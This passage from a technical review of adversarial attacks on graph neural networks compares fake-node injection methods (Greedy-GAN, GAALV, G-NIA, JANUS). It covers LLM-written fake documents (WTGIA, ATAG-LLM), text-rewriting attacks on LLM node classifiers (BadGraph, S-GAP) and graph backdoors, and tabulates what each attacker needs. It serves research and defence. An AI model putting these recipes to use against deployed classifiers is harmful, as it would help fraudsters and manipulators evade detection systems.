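Greedy-GAN adds a discriminator, a small network that classifies a node as real or fake from its features. The attacker maximises $J + c\,L$, where $J$ is the attack term, $L$ is the discriminator's error and $c$ sets its weight. In each round, the attacker makes 100 greedy changes to the fake nodes and then updates the discriminator 10 times. The attack optimises the links and features of particular fake nodes directly, without the generator network its name implies, so it has to start again for new targets.

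The table shows results for 100 randomly chosen targets. The number of fake nodes was 2.5% of the number of real ones, and each fake node had ten links on average. The detector's F1 score is lower when the fakes are harder to detect.

| Attack | Cora accuracy | Cora detector F1 | Citeseer accuracy | Citeseer detector F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | – | 73% | – |
| Random fake nodes | 79% | – | 69% | – |
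| Greedy | 3% | 0.67 | 4% | 0.77 |
| Greedy-GAN | 9% | 0.47 | 3% | 0.65 |

The attack budget was large. On Cora, it allowed about 68 fake nodes with about 680 links, or nearly seven links per target, while the average paper in Cora has four real links. But random fake nodes with the same budget had almost no effect, so the choice of links and features mattered.

The discriminator made the fake nodes harder to detect and reduced the attack's damage only slightly. On Cora, with a different way of normalising the adjacency matrix, accuracy stayed between 4% and 8% for every $c$ from 0.001 to 10, and rose to 33% only when $c$ was 1,000. But Wang and colleagues trained their detector on randomly generated nodes, not on Greedy-GAN's nodes. A model owner who had seen examples of the attack could train a better detector.

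Greedy-GAN also needs a fair number of fake nodes. Wang and colleagues added only three to attack a single node, so they left out the discriminator, which would have overfitted to them. The greedy attack alone made a GCN put the target in the class they chose 73% to 90% of the time. They also attacked GraphSAGE on a Reddit network of about 233,000 posts with continuous features. Adding fake nodes lowered its accuracy on single targets from 98% to 7%, while changing existing edges lowered it only to 95%.

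### GAALV: changes drawn from a latent code

Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton (2019) trained a generator in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling*. Their attack, GAALV, works on images, text and graphs. On graphs, it changes the features of existing nodes but not the edges.

1. The encoder, a GCN, reads the graph and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each node.
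2. The attacker draws random noise $\epsilon$ and computes the latent code $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$.
3. The decoder turns the code into a change $\delta$, and the node's new features are $x' = x + \delta$.

The loss has the two parts described above:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(s_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} s_k(x'),\, 0\big) + \lambda\big(\lVert x - x' \rVert_2 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big),$$

where $s_k$ is the victim's score for class $k$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the distribution of codes is from a standard bell curve. The original formula has a minus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward large changes, but the text describes both terms as penalties. The margin stops at zero, so there is no reward for pushing a node further once the victim is wrong.

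Bose and colleagues trained the generator on one set of nodes and tested it on others, with no further optimisation. They compared it with Nettack, a gradient-guided attack that optimises separately for each target, and with a version of GAALV that has no random code. The table gives success rates when the attacker changes the target's own features.

| Attack | Cora, training nodes | Cora, new nodes | Citeseer, training nodes | Citeseer, new nodes |
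|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 99% | – | 99% | – |
| GAALV | 88% | 91% | 81% | 82% |
| GAALV without randomness | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |

When the attacker could change only five of the target's neighbours, GAALV succeeded on 62% of Cora's training nodes and 54% of Citeseer's, compared with 33% and 38% for Nettack.

The random code is meant to let an attacker retry failed attacks with little computation. Bose and colleagues redrew the code up to 100 times for each failure and report improvements of 36% on Cora and 61% on Citeseer for direct attacks. These percentages must be shares of the remaining failures, because the first attempt had already succeeded on 91% of new nodes in Cora and 82% in Citeseer. The retries would raise the totals to about 94% and 93%, roughly what the version without randomness achieved in one attempt.

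These success rates are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the size of the changes on graphs. GAALV also adds arbitrary numbers to Cora's word features, so a paper in the dataset can contain a fraction of a word, as with TIRBA. The GAALV paper calls its setting white-box and leaves attacks without white-box access for future work. Once trained, the generator can run without the victim, but training it requires the victim's gradients throughout.

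### G-NIA: one node for each target

In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) tested how much damage an attacker can do with one fake node and one edge. They first optimised the fake node separately for every target, a method they call OPTI. It made a GCN misclassify 100% of nodes in a Reddit network, 98.6% in a network of Amazon products and 95.0% in the citation network Citeseer. The Citeseer attack allowed the fake paper as many words as the wordiest real one, and with the average number of words the rate was 87.0%.

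G-NIA trains a generator to do the same job in one pass.

1. It reads the target's representation in a surrogate GNN, together with two lists of the surrogate's weights, one for the target's true class and one for the wrong class that the surrogate considers most likely.
2. A small network turns these into the fake node's features.
3. Another network scores the target and each of its neighbours as a partner for the fake node. It takes the new features as input, so the edge can depend on them.
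4. The attacker adds the node, computes the margin on the surrogate, and updates both networks by gradient descent.

TIRBA later used the runner-up class in a similar way. G-NIA enforces realism with hard limits instead of a discriminator. It keeps continuous features within the range of real values and caps the number of words in a node with discrete features. It can still produce an unlikely combination of words.

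#### Sampling an edge that a gradient can pass through

During training, G-NIA chooses a partner by Gumbel-Softmax, which G2A2C uses for yes-or-no features. In the version for several candidates, candidate $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((s_i + \varepsilon\, n_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((s_j + \varepsilon\, n_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the candidate's score, $n_i$ is the Gumbel noise, $\varepsilon$ controls the amount of noise and $\tau$ is the temperature. Take three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0.5 and no noise. With $\tau = 1$ the weights are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and with $\tau = 0.1$ the first is above 0.999. If the second candidate then draws noise of 1.5, its total rises to 2.5 and its weight at $\tau = 0.1$ becomes 0.99. The noise makes the generator try different partners early in training, and Tao and colleagues reduce it as training continues.

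To choose $k$ edges or words, G-NIA repeats the step $k$ times and masks what it has already chosen. The weights are only nearly discrete during training, so a surrogate may receive a fake node with an edge of weight 0.99. The attacker rounds the weights at test time. G2A2C also rounds during training.

Tao and colleagues reimplemented NIPA, the reinforcement-learning attack that gives fake nodes noisy average features. They could reproduce its published damage only when they left those features as fractions. When they rounded the features so that each word was either present or absent, NIPA did about as well as random injection on Citeseer in their evasion tests. They suspect that NIPA's original results came largely from its unrealistic features.

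#### Results and the role of the surrogate

G-NIA made a GCN misclassify 99.9% of nodes that the generator had not trained on in the Reddit network, 98.8% in the product network and 85.6% in Citeseer, close to OPTI in each case. When one fake node attacked three nearby targets at once, the rates were 92.6%, 95.4% and 63.5%, respectively.

In these tests the attacker knew at least the victim's architecture. The attacker may also have had the victim model itself, because the paper uses the same symbol for the surrogate and the attacked model. Tao and colleagues then trained the generator on a GCN and used it against other architectures without querying them. AFGSM, the other attack in the table, uses an approximate gradient formula for GCNs to choose features and edges.

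| Network | Victim | No attack | AFGSM | G-NIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | GAT | 8.5% | 45.8% | 94.6% |
| Reddit | APPNP | 6.7% | 33.4% | 99.9% |
| Amazon products | GAT | 24.3% | 74.9% | 95.0% |
| Amazon products | APPNP | 18.6% | 67.7% | 99.1% |
| Citeseer | GAT | 21.1% | 38.6% | 36.5% |
| Citeseer | APPNP | 19.9% | 30.1% | 28.9% |

The choice of surrogate model made little difference with continuous features but a large difference on Citeseer. There, training on a GCN instead of the target's own architecture lowered G-NIA's rate from 73.7% to 36.5% against a GAT and from 41.5% to 28.9% against APPNP.

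In their tests of G2A2C, Ju and colleagues measured only 36.5% for G-NIA on Citeseer, 49 points below the original result, although both their surrogate and their victim were two-layer GCNs. Different training data, limits on words, and the original test's use of gradients from the victim itself could each explain part of the gap. If the gradients do, even a surrogate with the right architecture is a poor substitute for the victim on discrete data.

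### What does a trained generator save?

On the Reddit network, G-NIA takes about 2.5 milliseconds per target and OPTI takes 1.17 seconds, so the generator is nearly 500 times faster. OPTI could still attack all 10,004 nodes in a little over three hours, though Tao and colleagues call its computing time unbearable. These times also exclude G-NIA's training. As a rough estimate, if one pass over its 6,400 or so training nodes takes 2.5 milliseconds per node, about 720 passes take as long as running OPTI on the whole network, and training may run for up to 2,000. Training the generator is worthwhile on larger networks, or when the attacker must act quickly on targets that appear one by one.

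The generator also needs data. In these experiments, 80% of the nodes were available for training and validation, with their true labels. The generator takes the target's class as an input, so an attacker who doesn't know a new target's label has to guess it. New targets should also resemble those used in training. Tao and colleagues ensured this by splitting a single network at random, but a bank's new customers, or a platform's users a year later, might be less similar.

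A discriminator also makes training harder, because each network's task changes as the other learns. If the discriminator learns too fast, it rejects every fake with near certainty, and the generator gets little guidance on how to improve. G-NIA avoids this problem by having no discriminator, but its check on realism is cruder.

### JANUS: a generator trained on queries

Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *JANUS*, combine a GAN with reinforcement learning. Their generator is also the actor in actor-critic training, and its actions and reward are much the same as in G2A2C. The attacker therefore needs score queries, but no gradients from the victim or a surrogate. The generator's full loss is

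$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}}.$$

The policy term trains the generator to attack, and the other three terms encourage realistic output. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, a discriminator evaluates the whole altered graph, because fake nodes that each look normal can still form an odd pattern together. The generator also receives a latent code, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}$ rewards it when another network can recover that code from the finished graph. This is meant to tie the code to meaningful structural patterns.

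The last term compares the fake node's features $x$ with those of $n$ well-connected real nodes near the target. It uses optimal transport, the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. With a single fake node there is only one way to do this, which is to send an equal share to each real node. The cost is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2 = \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2 + \text{constant},$$

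where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the real nodes. So the term pulls the fake node towards an average, which may not look like any real node. If half of the neighbours have a value of 0 and half have 10, the cheapest fake value is 5. For yes-or-no words, the cheapest fake paper contains only the words that more than half of the neighbours share, and in a network like Cora that could mean almost none.

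The printed constraint is looser and requires only that the shares add up to one. With this constraint, the term equals the distance to the nearest real node, which is probably a better test of realism. Zhang and colleagues report that JANUS does more damage and is stealthier than earlier attacks, but a low score on this term wouldn't by itself show that a node is hard to detect.

### Are generative attacks gradient-free?

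Sun and colleagues say that generative models can attack without gradient information, and they cite three works in support. But one of these, GAALV, trains its generative model with the victim model's gradients.

*Multiscale Evolutionary Perturbation Attack on Community Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) attacks algorithms that divide a network into densely linked groups, either to hide a person or a group or to disrupt the whole division. It uses a genetic search over lists of links to add and delete. The search scores each list by how thoroughly the resulting groups mix members of the original ones, and penalises large changes. It uses no gradients, and the altered networks also fooled algorithms that the search had not used. No part of the attack learns to generate nodes or graphs, so it belongs with EvA and the genetic algorithm of 2018.

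The remaining work, *How Robust Are Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noise?* (Fox and Rajamanickam, 2019), studies random noise that they describe as non-adversarial, rather than an attack. They added random edges to an artificial graph, a ring with small house-shaped pieces attached, and retrained a GIN to recognise each node's position. Adding 25% more edges lowered the F1 score from nearly perfect to below 50%. They also generated extra training graphs by adding random edges, and training on these made the model more robust.

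| Attack | Source | Learned generator? | Attack signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-GAN | Wang and colleagues | No | Victim's gradients |
| GAALV | Bose and colleagues | Yes | Victim's gradients |
| G-NIA | Tao and colleagues | Yes | Gradients of a surrogate, possibly the victim itself |
| Evolutionary attack | Chen and colleagues | No | Output of a grouping algorithm |
| JANUS | Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Victim's loss, from queries |

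None of the survey's three examples is a generative model that attacks without using the victim's gradients. Such attacks exist, including JANUS, G2A2C and TIRBA, but they avoid gradients by using reinforcement learning, which the survey lists as a separate kind of attack. G-NIA is non-gradient only in the loose sense, and only if its surrogate is a different model from the victim.

An attacker without a surrogate can still use a neural network to generate features by training it through queries. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the limitation when they introduce QUGIA and argue that such an attacker has to search through combinations instead. They may be right, though, that a search is the better use of a small number of queries.

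### Diffusion models are mostly used for other purposes

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for generating images, and DiGress showed that they can generate realistic molecules. But most work on diffusion and graph security in 2025 and 2026 has dealt with privacy, backdoors or defence rather than producing adversarial graphs.

Privacy attacks use diffusion models to recover private data. In *Stealing Training Graphs from Graph Neural Networks*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2025) assume that a company has released a GNN trained on secret molecules. The attacker trains the diffusion model DiGress on similar public molecules, adjusts its starting noise so that its output resembles the secret data, and uses the GNN's weights to pick out likely training examples. This requires full access to the GNN. *DM4Steal* (2024) uses a diffusion model to infer private links.

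Other work attacks diffusion models themselves. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) recovers up to 36% of a model's training graphs exactly from the graphs it generates. The backdoor that Ye and colleagues plant in a molecule generator also targets a diffusion model. *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (2025) and *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead use diffusion to clean attacked graphs.

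RoBCtrl, which generates bot profiles with diffusion, comes closest to a diffusion-based node attack. Recommender systems are a related case, since users and the products they rate form a graph. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025) applies diffusion to shilling, in which an attacker plants fake users to influence recommendations.

Technical obstacles may explain why diffusion models are rarely used for attacks. A diffusion model builds its output over many denoising steps, so it loses much of the speed that makes generators attractive. The attack signal would also have to pass back through all those steps, many of which involve discrete choices of edges. Finally, DiGress learns from thousands of separate molecules, whereas an attacker on a citation or social network usually has one large graph.

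## What changes when a language model writes the text of fake nodes?

Someone who adds a paper to a citation network or a product to an online shop submits text, and the owner's software turns that text into numerical features. In most of the fake-node attacks described so far, the attacker skips this step and sets the features directly.

In a text-attributed graph, every node has a document, such as an abstract or a product description. An encoder turns each document into the feature vector that the GNN receives. A bag-of-words encoder records a 1 for each word in its fixed vocabulary that occurs in the document and a 0 for each word that doesn't. Neural encoders such as BERT, SBERT and GTR process the whole document and output a vector of real numbers that reflects its meaning.

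An attacker who chooses a fake node's features directly may produce a vector that no real document has, and a vector of fractions is easy to spot in a network where every other value is 0 or 1. The attacker also rarely knows which encoder the owner uses. Submitting text avoids both problems, but the attacker then controls the features only indirectly.

### Three ways to turn an attack into text

Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) were the first to study injection at the text level, in *Intruding with Words*. Their attacker sees the graph, the documents and all labels outside the test set, but not the victim model. They tried three methods, all evasion attacks.

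The first method optimises a feature vector, then uses Vec2Text, a model that reconstructs text from its encoding, to turn the vector into words. On Cora with GTR features, injecting the vectors directly lowered a GCN's accuracy from 87.2% to 31.1%. The reconstructed texts lowered it only to 71.4%, because their vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.14 to the intended ones. Keeping the vectors closer to those of real documents raised the similarity to 0.67 and lowered accuracy to 65.8%, but the texts were still incoherent.

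In the second method, a large language model (LLM) writes the text from general instructions, for example to mix several classes or to differ from the neighbouring papers. The text was readable, but the attack was weak, and accuracy on Cora never fell below 80%.

The third method, WTGIA, chooses the words first and has an LLM write around them.

1. Each fake node starts with an empty bag-of-words vector. The attacker uses a surrogate's gradients to switch on the most damaging words, up to a limit.
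2. The LLM writes a passage that contains these words. If the attacker runs an open model, they can also block it from producing the other words in the vocabulary.
3. The attacker checks which required words are missing, asks for corrections over several rounds, and keeps the version that uses the most.

WTGIA lowered accuracy on Cora from 86.5% to about 48% when the victim model used bag-of-words features. It relies on surrogate gradients, so it is a non-gradient attack only in the loosest sense.

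### Readable text against strong attacks

A short calculation by Lei and colleagues shows why the attacker wants many required words. Suppose the target's document contains $k$ vocabulary words and the fake one contains $m$, of which $a$ also occur in the target's document and $b = m - a$ are typical of other classes. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is $a/\sqrt{mk}$. If a defence cuts edges with a similarity of $c$ or less, the attacker needs $a > c\sqrt{mk}$, so the number of harmful words is at most

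$$b_{\max} = \max\left(\left\lfloor m - c\sqrt{mk} \right\rfloor,\, 0\right).$$

With $k = 20$ and $c = 0.2$, a fake document with 10 vocabulary words must share 3 with the target and can have 7 harmful ones. With 40 words, it must share 6 and can have 34 harmful ones.

Fitting 40 prescribed words into a short abstract is hard, though. As Lei and colleagues raised the word limit, the LLM left out a growing share of the required words. The attack grew stronger with the limit when they injected vectors directly, but on Cora and Citeseer the text attack was strongest at a limit of about 10% of the 500-word vocabulary, or 50 words, and weaker beyond that. Telling the LLM to stay within the network's subject made the text less conspicuous but less damaging.

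### ATAG-LLM: choosing among drafts

*Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ATAG-LLM, an attack in which the LLM writes the text and a surrogate model is used only to guide and select its drafts. The attack never queries the victim. The attacker sees the graph and its documents and knows the true labels of 10% of the test nodes, which the victim didn't train on. That is about 830 labels on Books-History, a network of books that Amazon customers buy or view together, and about 180 on Fitness-small, a similar network of fitness products.

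1. The attacker trains a two-layer GCN as a surrogate on these labels, and adds its own predictions as labels wherever its confidence exceeds 75%.
2. The attacker uses GNNExplainer to find the ten nodes near the target that matter most to the surrogate's prediction, and gives them weights $w_i$.
3. The attacker samples 1,000 real documents and picks the two least similar to the target as examples to imitate. The target's own text and that of its most important neighbour are examples to avoid.
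4. An LLM, GPT-4o-mini, drafts documents under three strategies. It either writes something unlike the target without any examples to imitate, imitates the examples, or blends their content and keywords. All drafts must fit the network's topic and a length limit.
5. With two drafts per strategy, the attacker has six candidates and keeps the one with the lowest similarity score.

The score compares a draft $a$ with the target $o$ and its important neighbours:

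$$S(o,a) = (1-\lambda)\cos(x_o, x_a) + \lambda \sum_i w_i \cos(x_i, x_a).$$

Lyu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so similarity to the target makes up nine tenths of the weight in a draft's score, and similarity to the neighbours makes up the rest. A draft with a similarity of 0.4 to the target and 0.7 to the neighbours scores 0.43. A second draft, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.1, scores 0.46. Lower scores are better, so the first draft wins even though the second is far less similar to the neighbours.

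A fake node's first edge normally goes to the target, and any further edges go to the nodes with the largest weights. The main experiments allow only one edge per fake node, so it goes to the target. Edge choice matters in a second test, where fake nodes may not link to the target. With ten fake nodes in this test, ATAG-LLM succeeded on 43.5% of targets in Fitness-small, while random LLM text attached to a random neighbour succeeded on 28.1%. On Books-History, both succeeded on 20.3%. The two attacks also use different text, so the gap on Fitness-small may not come from better edges.

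#### Results against feature-level attacks

The table gives success rates for ten fake nodes per target. EGNNGuard is a GNN that ignores edges between nodes with dissimilar features.

| Attack | Output | Books-History, GCN | Books-History, EGNNGuard | Fitness-small, GCN | Fitness-small, EGNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | Features | 42.7% | 18.3% | 40.9% | 4.8% |
| G2A2C | Features | 30.4% | 27.5% | 59.4% | 29.7% |
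| WTGIA | Text | 19.6% | 13.9% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Random LLM text | Text | 30.9% | 40.0% | 37.4% | 63.0% |
| ATAG-LLM | Text | 33.3% | 40.1% | 85.8% | 91.5% |

ATAG-LLM did best in three of the four columns, even though a feature-level attacker has more freedom. TDGIA could have directly injected the feature vector of any document that ATAG-LLM writes. Its lower rates on Fitness-small therefore reflect a poor search, probably because its surrogate was trained on so few labels.

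On Books-History, ATAG-LLM's selection process barely improved on random on-topic text. Lyu and colleagues suspect this is because of the length limit, which was about 840 words on Books-History, enough for random text to end up far from the target, and about 33 on Fitness-small. They also say their method succeeded more often against EGNNGuard than against the plain GCN because its text is inconspicuous. But random LLM text also did better against EGNNGuard, so ordinary on-topic writing seems to be enough to pass this filter.

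The budget of ten fake nodes was also generous, since an average product in Fitness-small has at most about eight real neighbours. With five fake nodes, ATAG-LLM still succeeded on 73.2% of targets against the GCN.

ATAG-LLM is only loosely a non-gradient attack, because the attacker trains the surrogate by gradient descent and GNNExplainer computes gradients through it. Only the writing and scoring of drafts use no gradients.

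### When the victim uses another encoder

Lyu and colleagues encoded all text with BERT, so their results don't show how ATAG-LLM would do if the owner chose a different encoder. Lei and colleagues tested the effect of changing the encoder on two of their own attacks. They measured a GCN's accuracy on Cora, which was 86.5% with bag-of-words features and 87.2% with GTR before any attack.

| Attack | Designed for | Victim uses bag-of-words | Victim uses GTR |
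|---|---|---|---|
| Vector turned into text | GTR | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| WTGIA | Bag-of-words | 48.3% | 78.2% |

Each attack lost most of its effect under the other encoder. Text reconstructed from GTR vectors contains many odd words missing from the bag-of-words vocabulary, so the bag-of-words encoder ignores them. When the attack designed for bag-of-words is tested under GTR, the 50 prescribed words can change a passage's word list more than its overall meaning.

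WTGIA did even worse in the tests in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where the attacker didn't know the encoder. It lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 85.5% to 83.9% when the encoder was TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are, and from 87.1% to 86.3% when it was SBERT.

BadGraph rewrites the target's text instead of adding nodes. It takes two LLM queries per target, costing about $0.0009. The attacker first uses their own graph encoder to find nodes very unlike the target. The LLM then chooses one of these as a new neighbour, disconnects the most relevant existing neighbour, and rewrites the target's title around a keyword from the new one. This lowered accuracy to 71.3% with TF-IDF and 56.0% with SBERT. The attack targets the text's meaning, and it transferred to both encoders but worked better on SBERT, which captures meaning.

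### Copied features and fake replies

An attacker may not need to write new text for fake nodes. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2025) gives each fake node the features of a real node, and uses a genetic search to choose the real node's class and the fake node's edges. The search scores each candidate by how much it changes the victim model's confidence in its predictions for nearby nodes, and by the fake node's PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the network.

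This attack meets the strictest definition of non-gradient, because the attacker trains nothing and needs only score queries. However, it is a poisoning attack, so the queries must go to an earlier version of the victim. The experiments also inject features, whereas a real attacker would have to copy or paraphrase the matching document.

Against a GNN with LLM-encoded text, fake nodes equal to 5% of the graph lowered accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 62.0%, compared with 63.7% for G2A2C and 65.8% for WTGIA. WTGIA did slightly better on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles. So recycled features can match LLM-written text, at least when the attacker can query the victim.

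Social media is a natural setting for fake text because anyone can reply to a public post. *SINCon* (2025) describes an attack on rumour detectors that classify a post together with its tree of replies. An LLM writes replies, and the attacker attaches each one to the most influential message in the tree. The attack stops once the detector no longer labels the post a rumour, so the attacker must be able to query the detector for its labels.

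### Victims that are language models

Some newer systems use an LLM to classify the nodes. In one design, the LLM reads a plain-text description of the target and its neighbours. In another, a separate network compresses the graph into tokens, units that the LLM processes like words. In *ZeroGAR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models, some of these two kinds and others based on GNNs, on graphs the models had not been trained on. They created the fake nodes using WTGIA with an SBERT surrogate. The table gives the average relative loss of accuracy.

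| Victim | Fake text nodes | Changed edges | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-based models | 19.22% | 18.37% | 8.28% |
| LLMs that read the graph as text | 0.69% | 3.10% | 21.19% |
| LLMs that read graph tokens | 7.01% | 2.45% | 20.27% |

Zhang and colleagues explain that fake nodes leave the target's own text intact, so an LLM can rely on that text when the neighbours are misleading. The average losses combine very different results, though. Among the LLMs that read text, two became slightly more accurate under injection, while Vicuna-7B, an older model, lost 7.8%. Almost all of the loss among the token-based models came from GraphGPT, which lost 33.2%. The others lost about 0.5% on average.

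*S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an attack designed for these victims, did only slightly better. It uses several cooperating LLM agents. One proposes which parts of the target's subject to keep and what misleading content to add. Another writes the text, chooses the edges and measures on a surrogate GNN how far confidence in the original label falls. A third turns the result into written feedback for the next attempt. The attacker needs the graph and the training labels but does not need to query the victim. The search uses the surrogate's scores but not its gradients, although training the surrogate still requires gradient descent.

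With one fake node and at most two edges, S-GAP succeeded on 0.6% to 12.7% of targets across three token-based LLMs and four networks. It beat the best rival by only 1.25 percentage points on average. Under the same limits, ATAG-LLM succeeded on 0.4% to 11.0% of targets. These rates are far below those on Fitness-small, but the attacker there could add many more nodes and was attacking a GNN.

S-GAP's clearer improvement was in the plausibility of its edges. A fake paper can be well written and still be an unlikely one for the target to cite. Li and colleagues had an LLM judge whether each new edge made sense given the two documents. On Cora, the LLM rated 69% of S-GAP's edges highly plausible, about the same as for real edges (67%), but only 3% of ATAG-LLM's and 4% of WTGIA's.

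Injection can do more damage if it exploits how the model encodes the graph. LLaGA, for example, represents each node's surroundings as a tree of fixed shape and fills empty positions with placeholders. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes attacks that put injected nodes in those positions. The attacks severely disrupted predictions on Cora and Citeseer but had a modest effect on PubMed. The attacker probably needs some control over how the tree is built, which is more access than the ability to post a document.

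Changing the target works much better than adding nodes. When S-GAP could rewrite the target's text and change up to two of its edges, it succeeded on 23% to 57% of targets. On Cora, BadGraph lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight LLM, from 71.9% to 17.0%. Rewriting text alone lowered it to 25.6%, and changing edges alone only to 67.0%.

These figures probably overstate the victims' errors. BadGraph prompts the LLM to make the new title fit the other node's category, so the rewritten paper may belong there, which would make the victim's new answer correct. An attacker who only adds nodes leaves the target's document unchanged, so a changed prediction is more likely to be a real mistake.

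## What must each attacker know, control and spend?

BadGraph needs only two LLM calls per target, but the attacker must be able to rewrite the target's text. A fraudster can edit the text on their own account but is unlikely to be able to edit a stranger's. Every attack has conditions like this, which determine who could carry it out. The table lists the conditions used in each paper's experiments. "Feedback" means outputs from the victim model.

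| Method | Stage | Knowledge of the graph | Feedback | Surrogate or labelled data | Control over training data | Control at test time | Edits and queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-S2V | Evasion | Graph and features | Labels or scores | True labels of practice targets | None | Edges | 1 edge; queries in training, none for new targets |
| ReWatt | Evasion | The attacked graph | Labels | None | None | Edges | 1–3 rewirings, one query each |
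| NIPA | Poisoning | Graph and features | None | Some true labels; simulated classifier | Fake nodes and their labels | None | 1–10% extra nodes; no queries |
| G2A2C | Evasion | Graph and features | Scores | None | None | Fake nodes | 1 node, 1 edge; total queries not reported |
| TEANI, TIRBA | Evasion | Graph and features | Scores | No surrogate | None | Fake nodes | 1 node, 1 edge; queries throughout training |
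| Genetic algorithm (2018) | Evasion | Graph | Scores | Target's true label | None | Edges | 1 edge; about 1,000 queries per target |
| EvA | Evasion | Graph | Labels of all attacked nodes | Their true labels, or good guesses | None | Edges | 1–20% of nearby edges; about 512,000 whole-graph queries |
| GRABNEL | Evasion | The attacked graph | Scores | Statistical model fitted to the queries | None | Edges | 40 queries per edit, at most 20,000 per graph |
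| Bandit attack | Evasion | Possible neighbours of the target | Scores | Target's true label | None | Target's edges | Up to 5 edges; 50 queries |
| QUGIA | Evasion | Graph and features | Scores | Labels of attacked nodes | None | Fake nodes | 1–5% extra nodes; one query per feature set tried |
| Random-graph backdoor | Backdoor | Only the altered graphs | None | None | 5% of graphs, with their labels | Trigger in each attacked graph | Trigger a fifth of average graph size; no queries |
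| GTA (original form) | Backdoor | Sample of similar data | Gradients of the attacker's own model | About 1% of the victim's training data | Trains and publishes the model | Trigger in each input | No queries |
| UGBA, DPGBA | Backdoor | Graph and features | None | Labelled nodes; surrogate | Triggers and labels on chosen nodes | Trigger on each target | 3-node triggers; no queries |
| GAALV | Evasion | Graph and features | Gradients in training, then none | Labelled nodes | None | Node features | No queries for new targets |
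| G-NIA | Evasion | Graph and features | None after training | Labels of 80% of nodes; surrogate or victim | None | Fake nodes | 1 node, 1 edge; no queries for new targets |
| JANUS | Evasion | Graph and features | Scores | Real nodes as examples | None | Fake nodes | Queries throughout training |
| WTGIA | Evasion | Graph and documents | None | All labels outside the test set; surrogate | None | Fake documents | No queries |
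| ATAG-LLM | Evasion | Graph and documents | None | Labels of 10% of test nodes; surrogate | None | Fake documents | Up to 10 nodes per target; no queries |

Nearly all attacks on node classifiers require the attacker to know the graph, or at least the part around the target node. This is easy for a citation network, which anyone can download, but hard for a payment network, where a bank's customer sees only their own payments. The requirement is rarely an obstacle in graph classification, because the attacker usually owns the molecule or circuit they submit.

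The need for true labels also depends on the attacker. A fraudster who wants to hide one account already knows that it is fraudulent, but someone who wants to lower accuracy across a whole network needs labels for many other people's accounts.

### What replaces the gradient

Most of the reinforcement-learning attacks query the victim model to make up for not having its gradient. NIPA uses a simulated victim instead, so it needs computation rather than queries. With 10% fake nodes on Cora-ML, Sun and colleagues allow the attacker to add about 1,600 edges. The reward after each edge depends on a classifier fitted to the newly poisoned graph, so an attacker who follows the formula literally must refit the classifier about 1,600 times in a single practice attack. NIPA needs nothing at test time. The fake nodes in these experiments were present only during training, so an attacker could delete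 the accounts before the model went into use.

A random-graph backdoor such as Zhang and colleagues' needs neither queries nor a simulated victim model, but the attacker must be able to alter the training graphs and their labels, and later alter each graph they want misclassified. If the model's owner checks the labels independently, the attack fails at the training stage, however good the trigger is.

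Attacks that use generative models mainly require data. G-NIA, for example, requires the true labels of 80% of the nodes. An outsider might collect that many topic labels from a public forum, but getting 80% of a bank's risk ratings would take something close to insider access.

### A query count for one attack

Few papers on reinforcement-learning attacks report how many queries training takes. *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) doesn't either, but it gives enough detail to work out a total. Its agent, G²-SNIA, adds words to a fake node one at a time, as TEANI does, but is trained to make the victim assign a particular label.

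The calculation is for a GCN on Citeseer, with 1,000 target papers and six possible labels. Each practice attack, or episode, adds 54 words, the number in the wordiest real paper. The agent collects 4,096 steps of experience per training epoch. It overtook the best attack based on a surrogate's gradients after four evaluations, which were 400 epochs apart. That gives

$$\text{episodes} = \frac{4 \times 400 \times 4{,}096}{54} \approx 121{,}000,$$

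$$\text{queries} = \text{episodes} \times 54 \text{ steps} \times 1 \text{ query per step} \approx 6.55 \text{ million}.$$

The attacker needs only one query per step. The reward compares the victim's scores before and after each word, and the attacker can save the earlier score instead of querying for it again, which would take about twice as many queries. At one query per second, 6.55 million queries take 76 days.

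The paper expresses the same effort as about 21 episodes for each pair of target and label, which it calls minimal compared with the number of possible word combinations. That is about 1,090 queries per pair, or 6,550 per target. The agent needs far fewer queries than a greedy search that tested every unused word at every step, which would need nearly 200,000 per pair. It needs no fewer than the 2018 genetic algorithm, which used about 1,000 per target, although that search changed edges and accepted any wrong label.

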